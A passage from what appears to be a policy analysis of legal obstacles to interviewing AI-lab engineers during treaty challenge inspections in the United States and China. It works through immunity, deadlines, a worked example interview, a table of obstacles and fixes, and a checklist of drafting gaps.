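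Immunity is harder to fit into an 84-hour inspection. An agency may order a witness to testify under immunity if the witness has refused or is likely to refuse, so it can prepare the order before the interview. But the Attorney General has to approve, and the Justice Department has generally asked its own prosecutors to apply about two weeks ahead. The agency could issue the order in time only if the Attorney General had already approved the witness or had staff ready to decide within a day. Enforcing the order in court would take far longer.

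Compelled interviews therefore need a separate deadline. Inspectors could have 24 hours to reach the site, 84 hours to examine records and conduct voluntary interviews, and 30 days to complete compelled ones, with more time if a court is involved. The main drawback is that witnesses would have longer to agree on a story, and A could leave the country. Copying the logs at the start would reduce the first risk. The resident inspectors that Choussat and Khoja propose would face less time pressure because they would already be inside the lab.

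### The example interview from start to finish

Suppose both countries have adopted these rules, and China requests a challenge inspection of A's lab. The lab receives notice at 9 a.m. on Monday and refuses consent by 1 p.m. A magistrate finds probable cause and signs a warrant that evening, and the inspectors enter on Tuesday at 8 a.m. They read the run logs first. A answers Q1 that afternoon with an independent lawyer present, then claims the privilege on Q2 and Q4. The Attorney General has already approved immunity for A, and prosecutors seal their copy of the logs. A receives the immunity order on Wednesday and answers both questions on Thursday, within the 84 hours. A separate session with two technical specialists covers Q3.

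The same week, the United States requests an inspection of B's lab. The Chinese lead agency arranges access within 24 hours and hands B the written authorisation before the first question. A Chinese official sits in on the interview, and the inspectors compare B's answers with the logs.

| Question | Engineer | Obstacle | Fix | What remains unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1. Work since January | A | NDA | Statutory permission to answer | Details of classified or weapons projects |
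| | B | Employer confidentiality; possible state secrets | Permission from the lab and the state | Projects on China's exclusion list |
| Q2. A run without human approval | A | Self-incrimination | Subpoena and immunity order | Runs A knew nothing about |
| | B | Officials may classify an embarrassing "yes" | A ban on classifying answers afterwards | Whether someone told B what to say |
| Q3. How the method works | A | Trade secrets; export controls | Disclosure permission, compensation and an export exception | Chip designs and weapons data without separate approval |
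| | B | Trade secrets; export and secrecy law | Permission from the lab and the responsible ministries | Methods that China excludes as military |
| Q4. Who ordered the run | A | Self-incrimination; NDA | The same immunity order and disclosure permission | Orders from a classified government customer |
| | B | Work secrets, state secrets and intelligence law | Written authorisation, checked against approval records | A secret order from an intelligence officer |

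Most of what A cannot answer falls under a stated exclusion, so inspectors would know something was missing and could ask for other evidence. They might not detect the most serious gap in B's answers, because B could follow a secret instruction while appearing to cooperate fully. The United States would therefore refuse more often in public, while inspectors would have more reason to doubt answers given in Beijing. They should give more weight to logs and chip records there, even though the written rules are the same for both countries.

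### Signs that the legal work is incomplete

A reviewer can find most gaps by comparing the treaty, the American statute and the Chinese authorisation side by side. These are warning signs:

- The treaty requires states to "assist" with interviews, but no national law names the agency that can order a witness to answer.
- The treaty protects whistleblowers from their employers but does not protect an engineer who has seen no violation.
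- The American statute provides subpoenas without immunity, or immunity without protection in immigration cases.
- The savings clause lets a state refuse without offering other evidence.
- The treaty treats an engineer's refusal and a government's refusal in the same way.
- The deadline for compelled answers expires when the inspection team leaves.
- An export exception covers the inspector who hears the answer but not the governments that read the report.
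- The Chinese authorisation approves "cooperation" in general terms, without naming B, the questions or the agencies that have agreed.

The two governments could also hold a practice interview before the treaty takes effect, with real engineers, independent lawyers and an invented training run. If a lawyer tells an engineer not to answer, the drafters should ask which law prompted that advice and fix that law before inspections begin.
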